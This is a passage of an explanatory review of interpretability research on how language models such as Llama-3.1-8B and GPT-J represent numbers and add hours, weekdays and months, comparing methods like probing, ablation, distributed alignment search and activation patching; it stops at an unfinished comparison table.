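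To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers ran a prompt such as "25 + 31 =" and replaced the activation at 25 with the fitted helix point for another number, such as 40. If the later layers use the helix, the logit for 71 should rise. In GPT-J, copying the full activation for the new number raised the logit of the new correct answer by up to 8.34, and the nine-coordinate helix raised it by 7.21. The circles without the line raised it by 6.83, the top nine PCA directions by 6.13 and a polynomial by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the flexibility of the fit alone doesn't explain the result.

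The helix only partly explains how models represent numbers. It did worse than PCA when GPT-J had to multiply by 1.5 (5.16 versus 6.65) or divide by 5 and drop the remainder (4.55 versus 5.24).

In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for both numbers to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the clock algorithm, but they could not isolate the step that combines the angles. They also found that the sum's helix influenced the answer less in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models, perhaps because Llama's MLPs have a more complicated design. So there is stronger evidence that Llama represents numbers on circles than that it adds them with the clock's formulas.

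### A wave without a usable remainder

A model's activations can contain a period-10 wave even if later layers can't extract a number's last digit from it. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every pretrained model they examined, including simple word embeddings. They also found these waves in a list of how often each number occurs in the training text. Round numbers are common in text, so these counts rise and fall regularly even when no model has learned arithmetic.

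A wave can be strong even when it doesn't help recover a number's last digit. Suppose a model stores each number as its last digit plus *B* times the number of tens. If *B* is 0.001, then 14 becomes 4.001 and 24 becomes 4.002, and the last digit is easy to read. If *B* is 1, then 5, 14 and 23 all become 5, so the last digit can't be recovered. The period-10 wave is equally strong in both cases, because the tens raise the average for every last digit by the same amount. Fu and colleagues prove more generally that a linear probe can recover a remainder only if the matching wave is present, but that the probe may do little better than guessing, however strong the wave is.

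Researchers trained models with about 300 million parameters on the same ten billion tokens of web text, then trained linear probes to read remainders from the number embeddings. They scored the probes on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. For the last digit, which is the remainder after dividing by 10, a transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older design that processes text through a running memory, stayed at chance even though its embeddings had a stronger wave repeating every 10 numbers. Giving the LSTM a residual stream like a transformer's largely fixed this.

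Changes to the training text also made a large difference to the transformer:

| Training text | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 85 |
| At most eight numbers in each sequence | 77 |
| Sequences cut to 64 tokens | 72 |
| At most one number in each sequence | 45 |
| Sequences cut to two tokens | 41 |
| Numbers exchanged between sequences | 29 |
| Every number redrawn at random, keeping overall frequencies | Chance |

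The waves looked nearly the same in every row. The optimiser, which adjusts the weights during training, mattered less. Changing it from Muon to AdamW lowered the transformer's score from 85 to 72 but slightly raised the score of Mamba-2, another recent design.

The tokeniser, which decides how text is split into tokens, mattered most when models trained only on addition. When numbers of up to nine digits were split into blocks of three, the models learned to represent remainders for 2, 5 and 10 nearly perfectly. Each output block is a sum modulo 1000 (plus any carry), so the task includes modular addition. When each number fit in one token, accuracy on the remainders stayed near chance. This may explain why the GPT-2-XL that Zhou and colleagues had earlier trained from scratch on single-token sums developed no such waves and reached only 94.4% accuracy.

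The periods also depend on the number system. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, addition in base 15 produced readable remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15. In models trained on ordinary text, the remainders for 2, 5 and 10 were readable, but those for 3, 7 and 9 could be read only with near-chance accuracy. An adjustable cycle for weekdays would need a period of 7, which these number embeddings don't readily supply, so a model would have to build it elsewhere. Training on months doesn't seem to create a period of 12 either. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on month questions sharpened only its base-10 periods.

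### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied Llama 3 (8B and 70B), Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They concluded that these models add using a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each make some answers a little more likely, rather than a single algorithm. For "226 − 68 =", for example, one neuron in Llama 3 8B responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to even numbers or to a particular remainder. Together, several such rules give 158 the highest score.

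About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for most of the model's arithmetic, and an automatic procedure matched 91% of these neurons to a rule. Switching off all neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the questions covered by that rule from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and had less effect on other questions. When the model made mistakes, the rules that applied gave less support to the correct answer on average, but a shortage of rules was not the cause.

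Much of this is compatible with circles. A neuron that responds to even results is a coarse reading of a period-2 wave, and one that responds to results between 150 and 180 could get that range from waves with long periods. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) similarly suggests, from a small study of individual neurons, that the heuristics may be parts of circuits that each handle one digit of the answer. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use Fourier features but call them a partial view of the mechanism.

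The disagreement is over whether the neurons work together to compute the sum as a single quantity, which later layers read. Nikankin and colleagues' ablations show that the rules matter, but ablating a model that computes such a sum could give the same results. Kantamneni and Tegmark successfully replaced GPT-J's activations at the last position with a helix for the sum, which is evidence that the quantity exists, at least in that model. But they could not isolate the angle addition, so a collection of separate rules could still be producing the quantity.

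Neither account implies that different tasks will use the same neurons. Nikankin and colleagues found that, for each of the four basic operations, roughly 45% of the important neurons were unique to that operation, so even addition and subtraction share only some of their important neurons.

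## How can one test whether two tasks share machinery?

Some tests for shared machinery only record a model's activations while it answers normally. Others change something inside the model and check whether its answer changes as predicted. Only the second kind can show that the model uses the information found in its activations.

### Comparing recorded activations

Comparing the shapes of the two tasks' activations is the weakest test. A researcher records activations for months and for hours, fits a plane to each set, and checks whether both form rings in the right order. But twelve activations with thousands of coordinates are almost always linearly independent, so a linear map can place them on a circle in any order, even alphabetical. A ring is therefore no evidence if it contains only the activations used to fit it.

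Desai and Pendharkar guarded against this by fitting each circle on some wordings of a question and testing it on others. They also repeated the fit 100 times with shuffled labels, and accepted a circle only if it beat at least 95% of those fits. A stricter check would be to fit the circle on eleven months and predict where the twelfth lies. Even a real match in shape is weak evidence that two tasks share machinery, because word counts can produce one circle for weekdays and another for months.

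Another test is to train a probe on one task and apply it unchanged to the other. A linear probe estimates a quantity as **w** · **h** + *b*, where **h** is the activation and training sets the weights **w** and the constant *b*. One could train it to recover the sum from prompts such as "6 + 8 =", then apply it to "six months after August". If it gives 14, and is as accurate on other calendar questions, the network represents the sum along the same direction and on the same scale in both tasks.

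A probe that works on both tasks may still not have learned the sum. Larger offsets go with larger sums in both tasks, so a probe that recovered only the offset would do fairly well on both. Comparing questions with the same offset tests for this, and training on shuffled labels shows how much a probe can memorise. A probe can also fail when the tasks do share a representation. If month activations differ from plain-sum activations by a constant shift, the probe may have the right **w** but the wrong *b*. Finally, a probe can succeed by using information that the model ignores, which is why Feucht and colleagues also changed activations along their probes' directions.

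One can also measure the angles between two tasks' subspaces. Suppose the matrices **R**₁ and **R**₂ each have *k* columns, which are perpendicular unit vectors spanning one of the subspaces. A simple measure of overlap is

overlap = ‖**R**₁ᵀ**R**₂‖² / *k*

where ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for subspaces at right angles. Random subspaces in *d* dimensions have an average overlap of *k*/*d*, which is about 0.002 for eight-dimensional subspaces of Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096-dimensional residual stream.

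An overlap of 0.1 would be far above the level expected for random subspaces, yet most of the two subspaces would still be separate. Random subspaces are also a lenient baseline, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and subspaces for unrelated quantities may overlap in those directions. The subspace for an unrelated quantity at the same layer is a fairer comparison. Angles between subspaces don't show whether February and 02:00 lie at the same place within a shared subspace.

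### Counting shared components and switching them off

To compare components, researchers find a circuit for each task separately and count how many parts the circuits have in common. The usual measure is the Jaccard similarity,

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

which is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. If the month circuit has 20 neurons, the hour circuit has 30, and 10 neurons belong to both, then *J* = 10/40 = 0.25.

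The score depends on the sizes of the circuits. If a circuit of 15 neurons lies entirely inside one of 28, *J* is only 15/28 = 0.54. The fraction of each circuit's neurons that are shared is therefore worth reporting too. *J* should also be compared with the value expected by chance. Two random sets of 100 neurons from a layer of 14,000 would share less than one neuron on average, giving a *J* of about 0.004.

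A high overlap score may only mean that the shared components are active in almost any task. If the score is low, the search may have found just one of several equivalent circuits. The score also depends on the method used to select the components, so researchers still have to show that each task needs them.

Ablation tests this. The researcher sets the month neurons to zero and measures accuracy on both months and hours. If both fall, both tasks depend on at least some of these neurons. The reverse experiment keeps the chosen neurons and switches off the rest of the layer. Desai and Pendharkar scored it as

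sufficiency = (*M*_only − *M*_null) / (*M*_full − *M*_null)

Here *M* is the correct answer's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong answers. The subscripts stand for the circuit alone, the layer with every neuron off, and the intact model. If the three values of *M* are 4.2, 1 and 5, sufficiency is (4.2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.8, the lowest value they accepted when choosing a circuit.

Switching off any large group of neurons may do general damage, especially if zero is an unusual value for them. The comparison should therefore include random sets of equal size. Desai and Pendharkar used 20 such sets for each circuit, also matched for typical activation strength. Testing the network on an unrelated task, such as naming capital cities, would show whether the damage is specific to arithmetic. Later components can also compensate for missing ones, so an important neuron may look dispensable.

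Ablation does not show what the ablated neurons contribute. Both tasks might need the same neurons to recognise that a question asks for an amount of time, while the network does the arithmetic elsewhere.

### Patching within one task

Patching can test what an activation represents. Take these two prompts:

- **Original:** two months after April (answer: June)
- **Source:** six months after October (answer: April)

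Once the activation at the last word position holds both the month and the offset, copying all of it from the source run should make the model give that run's answer, "April". To find where the model represents the starting month, the researcher has to change only that month, from April to October, and keep the offset of two. The model should then answer "December".

The starting month is unlikely to have neurons of its own. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this problem with a tiny network that outputs "true" only when both its inputs are 1. Its hidden layer rotates the two inputs by 20°, so the value of each hidden neuron depends on both. The network outputs "true" if the two neurons' values add up to more than 1.8. For the inputs (0, 1), the values are −0.34 and 0.94, so the output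 is "false".

Changing the first input to 1 should make the output "true". But if we copy only the first neuron's value, 0.60, from a run on (1, 1), the total is 1.54 and the output stays "false". If we instead undo the rotation, replace the first coordinate with its value from the (1, 1) run, and rotate back, both neurons take their values for (1, 1). The total is then 1.88 and the output is "true".

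In a language model nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Geiger and colleagues therefore introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns it. In the version that Feucht and colleagues used, DAS learns a matrix **R** with one row for each dimension of the residual stream and *k* columns, which are perpendicular unit vectors. These columns span the subspace to patch. If **h**ₒ is the activation from the original prompt and **h**_c the one from the source prompt, the patched activation is

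**h** = **h**ₒ + **R**(**R**ᵀ**h**_c − **R**ᵀ**h**ₒ)

**R**ᵀ**h**_c gives the source's *k* coordinates in the subspace, and **R**ᵀ**h**ₒ gives the original's. Multiplying their difference by **R** gives a full-length vector, which the patch adds to the original activation. The part of the activation at right angles to the subspace stays the same.

Suppose there are three dimensions and **R** has one column, (0.6, 0.8, 0), with the original **h**ₒ = (1, 2, 5) and the source **h**_c = (4, 3, −1). The original's coordinate along **R** is 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2, and the source's is 2.4 + 2.4 = 4.8. The difference is 2.6, so the patch adds 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) to the original and gives (2.56, 4.08, 5). The result has the source's coordinate, 4.8, and its third entry is still 5.

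Training needs a target for each pair of prompts, which comes from the hypothesis. For the starting month, the hypothesis replaces 4 with 10 and keeps the offset of 2, so the sum is 12, or December. The loss for this pair is

loss = −log *p*(December, given the patched run)

The loss is 0.69 if the model gives December a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if it gives December a probability of 0.9. Gradient descent adjusts **R** over many pairs to lower the average loss, while the model's weights stay fixed. To look for the answer instead of the starting month, one uses the source's answer, April, as the target.

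Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of test pairs for which the patched model gives the predicted answer. The researcher also has to choose the size *k*. Feucht and colleagues tried every size up to 8 for weekdays and months, and up to 16 for hours and plain sums. A variant in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) instead learns the size during training.

Patching random subspaces with the same number of dimensions shows how much of the effect comes from the size of the patch alone. Testing on unseen wordings shows whether the subspace depends on the phrasing. Testing on unseen months and offsets checks for overfitting, which is a risk because **R** has over 32,000 entries when *k* is 8, while there are only 288 month questions with offsets of up to two years. Testing on new pairs is a weak check if both prompts in each pair already appeared in other training pairs.

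Researchers can also mislabel a subspace that has a high IIA. Geiger and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word. DAS found a subspace that behaved exactly as if it represented whether the first word implied the second (as "dog" implies "mammal"), but it turned out to contain the identities of the two words separately. Similarly, a subspace that seems to contain the sum 14 might contain 6 and 8 separately. One can check by looking for a smaller subspace inside it where an intervention changes only the 8.

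Patching within one task doesn't test whether two tasks share machinery. Feucht and colleagues trained DAS separately on hours, weekdays, months and plain sums, and found that the model switched from representing the inputs to representing the answer at the same layer in all four. Four separate mechanisms at the same depth could produce the same result.

### Patching and steering between tasks

Patching activations from one task into another tests whether the two tasks share machinery. For example, one can copy the model's internal result for "6 + 8 =" into a month question. If the model then predicts the month that matches the sum, and does so for many sums, its later layers can use a result from plain addition to answer month questions.

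Feucht and colleagues patched the combined span of the two tasks' answer subspaces. They trained each subspace only on its own task, so training never rewarded February as the response to 6 + 8. This test is much harder to pass than one that trains DAS directly on pairs from both tasks.

A single success is weak evidence, because the patch might make February more likely whatever its source. The researcher should also vary the sum and check that the answer changes with it, so that 13 gives January and 15 gives March. Experiments that damage the model and then try to repair it need a further control, because any healthy activation might help by restoring the normal level of activity. Desai and Pendharkar therefore compared two donors from the same task, one that performed the right operation, such as a step of one, and one that performed a different operation, such as a step of two. The donor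 with the right operation repaired much more of the damage.

Steering sets an activation to a chosen value instead of copying it from another run. It requires an explicit account of how the model represents the quantity. Feucht and colleagues used probes for the sine and cosine of the sum on circles with several periods, which they had trained only on plain addition. Suppose that for a month question the probes for period *T* give the values *ŝ* and *ĉ*, at a distance *r* = √(*ŝ*² + *ĉ*²) from the centre. To change the sum to *n*′, they set

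**h**′ = **h** + (*αr* sin *θ* − *ŝ*)**ŵ**_sin + (*αr* cos *θ* − *ĉ*)**ŵ**_cos, with *θ* = 2π*n*′/*T*

where the two vectors **ŵ** are the probes' directions, scaled to length one. "Four months after March" has the sum 7, which lies at 252° on the circle with period 10. Moving it to 216°, and adjusting the other circles in the same way, changes the sum to 6, so the answer should change from July to June.

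Feucht and colleagues strengthen the change by a factor *α*, which they set to 10. A change this large may move the activation well outside its normal range. If the experiment succeeds, it shows that later layers respond to these directions as predicted, but it is weaker evidence that those layers normally depend on these directions alone. Two useful controls are making changes of equal size in random directions and repeating the experiment with a smaller *α*.

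### Can a patch create the pathway it seems to find?

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a patch can produce the predicted change in the answer through a route that the network doesn't normally use. Its example is a network that copies its input *x*. The three hidden units have the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third, so only the third unit contributes to the output in normal runs.

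Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which excludes the third unit, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5, so the patch fully succeeds. It does so by using variation in the first unit, which has no effect on the output, to change the second unit, which affects the output but normally stays constant across inputs.

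Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small, which completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a book to" with "Mary". They used DAS to find a single direction for the order of the two names, once among the neurons of the layer 8 MLP and once in the residual stream after that layer. For each patch, they measured the percentage of the correct name's lead over the wrong name that it removed. A value above 100% means the wrong name came out ahead on average. They then patched using only the part of each direction that can affect the output of the relevant later weights, and finally patched the whole activation.

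| Location | Learned direction | Detectable part only | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 MLP neurons | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself, and patching all the neurons slightly strengthened the correct answer. Makelov and colleagues even found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They recommend patching the residual stream, because everything that earlier layers contribute at that position must pass through it.

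Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), a group that includes all five researchers who introduced DAS, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the same check to the third unit of the copying network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. The part of that unit's direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along that part alone keeps only 20% of the effect, so the check would reject the correct answer.

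They also pointed out that the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only about 4% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. The residual stream direction changed it in about 70%. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection and argued that several components may each contribute part of a signal, so a component that removes almost half of the lead is important even if it seldom changes the answer.

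The counterexample shows that splitting a direction into parts isn't a sufficient test on its own, but it doesn't explain why one direction in the MLP had a large effect when the whole MLP had almost none. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that, to a first approximation, the effects of an activation's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole activation. So one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the answer in the opposite direction.

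In their two-dimensional example, the input changes the activation by (1, 0), and the output increases by 1 for each unit along either axis. Patching the whole activation has an effect of 1. Patching along the best single direction has an effect of 1.207, and patching along the direction at right angles to it has an effect of −0.207. If the output instead depends only on the second axis, patching the whole activation has no effect, but patching along a direction halfway between the axes has an effect of 0.5. Makelov and colleagues described this kind of illusion.

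Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of the excess in real models to the training target. The usual DAS loss keeps falling as the effect grows, so training favours directions that have a larger effect than patching the whole activation. When they trained DAS to match the effect of the whole activation instead, most of the excess disappeared. They conclude that a larger effect from a learned subspace isn't stronger evidence, and that researchers should report the effect of the whole-activation patch alongside that of the subspace.

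Feucht and colleagues used the usual loss, but they patched the residual stream and measured interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which counts changed answers and ignores how far the new answer's score exceeds the others. Patching the whole activation provides a ready comparison for the final answer, but not for the starting month, because it would also replace the offset. A fair comparison for the starting month needs a source prompt with the same offset, such as "two months after October".

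### Can a flexible map fit any algorithm?

DAS rotates an activation, swaps some coordinates and rotates it back. A more flexible reversible function could replace the rotation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if this function has no limits, any network that solves a task can match any algorithm for it perfectly.

The proof assumes that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, that every output is reachable from each layer, and that the algorithm's steps fit across the network's layers. Each activation then identifies its input, so the function can compute whatever the algorithm needs from the activation and place the result in the coordinates to be swapped. After the swap, the function's inverse can turn the coordinates into an activation that produces the required answer. If the function is flexible enough,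 the test could therefore support equally well the claims that Llama adds and then converts and that it rotates around a 12-step circle.

Sutter and colleagues tested this on the task with the two names, using language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their flexible functions reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. A high IIA from such a function therefore shows only that the function was powerful enough to produce it.

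Restricting the search to linear maps removes much of this freedom. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to a perfect score only after training, and their success roughly followed the model's own ability. The restriction may also exclude few representations that models actually use. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that, as of August 2025, nobody had found a pretrained language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly. Linear maps can also handle circular representations, because a circle lies in a plane and a linear map can isolate that plane.

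But a linear map can still give misleading results. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the IIA of linear maps was sometimes higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that the maps had partly learned the task themselves. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear maps that are more flexible than rotations link causally unrelated features, so that the gender of a sentence's subject seems to control whether its verb is singular or plural. Running DAS on a copy of the model with random weights would show how much of the score comes from the method.

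Testing generalisation is the better safeguard. The proof shows that a perfect map exists, but not that training on limited data will find one that works on other data. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the learned map failed. Patching between tasks is a harder version of this test. There would be no reason to expect a map that had memorised month answers to turn the result of "6 + 8 =" into February, let alone to do the equivalent for dozens of other sums.

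### What each test can establish

| Test | Sense of sharing | Most important controls |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing shapes | Shape | Shuffled labels, unseen wordings |
| Applying a probe to another task | Directions, whether or not the model uses them | Shuffled labels, fixed offset |
| Angles between subspaces | Directions, but not the positions of values | Random and unrelated subspaces |
| Component overlap | Components | Random sets of equal size |
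| Ablation | Components that both tasks need | Random sets of equal size, an unrelated task |
| Patching within a task | None by itself | Random subspaces, unseen wordings, whole-activation patch |
| Patching between tasks | Directions that both tasks use; computation, if intermediate sums transfer both ways | Other sums, a donor with the wrong operation |
| Steering with another task's probes | Directions to which both tasks respond | Random directions, smaller pushes |

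## Does Llama handle hours, weekdays and months with one mechanism?

Feucht and colleagues ran most of these tests on Llama-3.1-8B. They first traced where the model combines its inputs in each task, then patched results from plain sums into cyclic questions and vice versa.

### The four tasks

| Task | Example | Starting items | Offsets | Prompts | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | "What month is six months after August?" | 12 | 1 to 24 | 288 | 65.3% |
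| Weekdays | "What day is three days after Friday?" | 7 | 1 to 14 | 98 | 71.4% |
| Hours | "It is now 22:00. What time will it be in four hours?" | 24 | 1 to 48 | 1,152 | 70.8% |
| Addition | "6+8=" | 1 to 100 | 1 to 100 | 10,000 | 97.2% |

The cyclic questions spell out the offset as a word, and the month and weekday questions also start from a name, while plain sums contain only digits and symbols. So if a month question and a plain sum share an internal result, shared wording in the prompts can't explain it.

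Offsets go up to two full cycles, so several sums can have the same answer. For example, September is correct for sums of 9, 21 and 33. The model does better when offsets stay within one cycle, answering 82% of month questions, 92% of weekday questions and 97% of hour questions correctly. Most of its errors in that range are on questions that wrap around.

### Where the inputs meet

Feucht and colleagues first copied whole activations from one prompt to another, using 4,096 prompt pairs for each cyclic task. In the weekday task, copying the activation at the last word position after about layer 18 (counting the 32 layers from 0) made the model give the source prompt's answer. The model might compute the answer at that position, or compute it elsewhere and move it there.

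An experiment on the offset helps to decide between these. The researchers copied the last position's activation at layer 15 from "two days after Monday" into "five days after Thursday". In 81% of such cases, the model added the copied offset to the original starting day, which here gives Saturday, two days after Thursday. So at layer 15 the last position already has the offset but not yet the starting day or the answer, and the model must combine the two inputs there in a later layer.

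Copying whole activations at the last position can't isolate the starting day, because the offset arrives there first and is copied too. But changing the activation at the starting day's position affects the answer only up to about layer 17, so Feucht and colleagues infer that an attention head in layer 18 moves the day to the last position. A layer's attention heads run before its MLP, so the MLP in the same layer can then combine the day with the offset.

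Distributed alignment search (DAS) gave more precise results. The researchers used only prompts that the model answered correctly and tested each subspace on 512 held-out pairs. The table shows interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches that produced the predicted answer, before and after the layer-18 MLP.

| Task | Input concept, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
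|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

In the cyclic tasks, one can change the month or the offset separately just before this MLP. Just after it, accuracy for the starting month drops by about 80 percentage points, and a subspace for the answer takes its place. Much of the computation that combines August with six therefore happens in this MLP.

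For the answer column, patching between month questions can't distinguish a subspace that contains 14 from one that contains February. Patching either into another month question makes the model say "February", since later layers would convert the 14 to February.

For plain addition, patching one of the two numbers gave the predicted sum in only 62% to 64% of cases, far above chance but well below the 94% to 99% for weekdays and hours. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model has already partly fused the two numbers by this point. This is plausible because 6 and 8 play the same role in a sum, whereas "six" and "August" play different roles in a month question. But each number also has 100 possible values, and the best subspace for the first number was the largest they tried, with 16 dimensions, so a larger one might separate the numbers better. Either way, the evidence that the tasks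 share a format is stronger for the MLP's output than for its input.

### A common timetable is weak evidence

Feucht and colleagues interpret the common switch at layer 18 as evidence of a shared mechanism. This is weak evidence on its own, because other arithmetic in closely related models shows similar timing across layers.

In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) restricted how Llama-3-8B could move information between positions while it added three numbers. They replaced what each position had computed in layers 0 to 14 with its average over prompts that had the same token there, which erased any information it had about the other numbers. They then let the last position receive information from the others only in layers 15 and 16, so the rest of the calculation had to happen at that position. The restricted model still solved 99.5% of the problems that the intact model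 got right.

The same restrictions also preserved 98.7% of Llama-3-8B's correct subtractions. But Nikankin and colleagues found that each basic operation has many important neurons of its own, so operations can share the same timing without sharing all their components. Even for plain addition, the match is imperfect in Llama-3.1-8B, where the restricted model kept 99.5% of the correct three-number sums but only 77.1% of the two-number ones.

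The overlap between subspaces is somewhat better evidence. Feucht and colleagues paired the closest directions in two tasks' subspaces and averaged the cosines of the angles between them. The average is 1 if the smaller subspace lies inside the larger and 0 if the two are at right angles. For the answer subspaces, it rose around layers 16 to 20, well above the level for 1,000 pairs of random 16-dimensional subspaces. That random level should be about 0.05 in a space this large. The subspaces for the input concept and the offset also overlapped much more than random ones.

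DAS started each search among the directions in which that task's activations vary most. Some of this overlap may therefore only mean that those directions are similar across tasks. The overlap's peak in the layers where the model combines its inputs is harder to explain this way.

### Copying a plain sum into a month question

Feucht and colleagues tested whether Llama can use the result of a plain sum to answer a month question. They copied part of the activation from prompts such as "6+8=" into month questions. The copied part was limited to the two tasks' combined answer subspaces, which have at most 24 dimensions at layer 18. If Llama adds first and then converts the sum to a month, the patch from "6+8=" should make it answer "February".

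Patches of this kind at layer 18 produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in all three cyclic tasks. Random guessing would succeed 14% of the time for weekdays, 8% for months and 4% for hours. The researchers used only sums up to twice the cycle's length, since the model often fails to convert larger ones even in normal runs. For months, the success rate was comparable to the model's 78% accuracy on ordinary questions with sums in that range.

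The model did not answer the patched month questions with the number 14. The later layers therefore turned the patched-in number into a month instead of just repeating it. Accuracy on these questions fell as the sum grew, in nearly the same pattern as on unpatched month questions, as one would expect if the sum from "6+8=" goes through the same conversion as a sum the model computes for itself.

These results are hard to reconcile with separate machinery for months. They are also evidence against an adjustable cycle that treats plain sums as steps on a very long circle. Such a cycle would have turned most sums into the wrong month, so the success rate could not have come close to that of ordinary questions.

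The hour results are harder to interpret because the model writes hours as numbers. "14" is the correct answer both to "6+8=" and to what time it will be six hours after 08:00. A patch that only copied the sum across would therefore pass the test whenever the sum was below 24. Only sums of 24 or more test the conversion, such as 22 + 4, where the model should answer 02, not 26. Hours were also the only cyclic task in which the patch made the model output the source number itself.

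The difficulty with weekdays is that the prediction depends on how the model numbers the days. When Feucht and colleagues patched weekdays into plain sums, the answers were four higher than expected with Monday as 1, so they counted Monday as 5 when patching in the other direction. The shift worked there too, which is some confirmation, but only seven shifts are possible. Months remain the clearest of the three cases.

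### Copying a month question into a plain sum

Patching in the opposite direction can reveal a number that the model never outputs when it answers a month question. The researchers copied the result of questions such as "six months after August" into unrelated plain sums. In this example, the model should answer the plain sum with 14 if the subspace holds the total before wrapping (8 + 6), and most naturally with 2 if it holds only February's place in the cycle.

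The model gave the pre-wrap sum, such as 14, in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. It never answered with a month, and the patch never raised the probability of one. The pre-wrap sums are more informative than the absence of months, because a prompt like "31+45=" strongly favours a number anyway.

The extra 100 makes some sense because 14 and 114 fall at the same point on all six of the model's number circles. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent hundreds in clock and calendar questions because it never needs them. The later layers may then take the hundreds from whatever the patch left unchanged. If so, 114 should be more common when the original plain sum was above 100, which would be easy to check. Counting 114 as a success seems fair, since it still distinguishes 14 from 2.

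Questions with the same answer but different sums are the best test of a purely cyclic mechanism. "One month after August" and "thirteen months after August" both give September, but the sums are 9 and 21. On a 12-step circle, 9 steps and 21 steps end at the same point. A mechanism that only turned around this circle would have the same result for both questions, so patching either result into a plain addition problem should give the same number. In the experiment, questions with the same answer month but different sums always led to different numbers.

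The difference in offset between the two questions, 1 in the first and 13 in the second, probably doesn't explain the patch's effect. Feucht and colleagues grouped their results by sum, and the answers followed the sum even though each group could mix many pairs of months and offsets. "Nine months after December", for example, also has a sum of 21, but its offset is 9. A model could also distinguish 9 from 21 by storing a position on the 12-step circle together with the number of completed turns. But the layers that finish plain sums would then have to convert "one turn and nine steps" into 21, which ordinary sums don't require them to learn.

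The model often computed the right sum even when it gave the wrong month. On questions it answered incorrectly, such as "twenty months after October", patching the result into a plain addition problem gave the correct total, here 30, in 63% of cases. Many of the errors therefore arise after the addition. This would be very odd if the model found the month first and derived the number from it.

The hour task shows most directly that the model reaches the sum before wrapping it, because both the sum and the answer are numbers. When the researchers patched an hour question into a plain sum at the middle layers, they got the unwrapped sum, such as 26, while patching at later layers gave the wrapped hour, such as 2.

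Hours could also be patched into plain sums quite well at layer 16, before the layer-18 MLP. Unlike a month, which first has to be converted to a number, "22:00" already contains the number 22. Feucht and colleagues suspect that the patch works because this makes the inputs for hour problems and plain sums similar early on.

Patching in both directions shows that a sum from either kind of prompt is at the same place in a common subspace, and that the layers that finish each task can use a sum from the other. It doesn't yet show that the same neurons produce those sums. Feucht and colleagues traced this addition to 28 neurons in the layer-18 MLP.

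### The missing circle

If a model adds months by rotating around a ring, it should also represent the answer on a ring at the point where it combines the inputs. Feucht and colleagues looked for this ring in the top five principal components, as in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*.

At the position of the starting day or month, the researchers found the expected ring across the layers. At the last position, they couldn't reliably find a ring for the answer until layers 22 to 25, but patching could already change the answer several layers earlier. The ring therefore seems to form after the calculation rather than take part in it.

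This is weaker evidence than the patching, because five PCA directions contain only the largest sources of variation, and a fainter ring could lie outside them. Engels and colleagues saw no obvious ring of answers in the main PCA directions at the last position in Mistral 7B. But after they estimated and subtracted the parts of each activation that depended on the starting day alone or on the offset alone, what remained at layer 25 formed a very clear ring of answer days. The same subtraction at layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B would better test whether a ring is missing there or only hidden.

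The comparison between 9 and 21 doesn't have this weakness, because it doesn't depend on finding a ring. Even if layer 18 contained a faint ring of months, the layers that finish a plain sum could not get 21 from it.

### Does this contradict the earlier work on circles?

Engels and colleagues concluded that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use their circles to do modular addition, and called the circles the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. Feucht and colleagues concluded that Llama-3.1-8B adds without the circle, but the two groups tested different stages of the process.

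| | Engels and colleagues | Feucht and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
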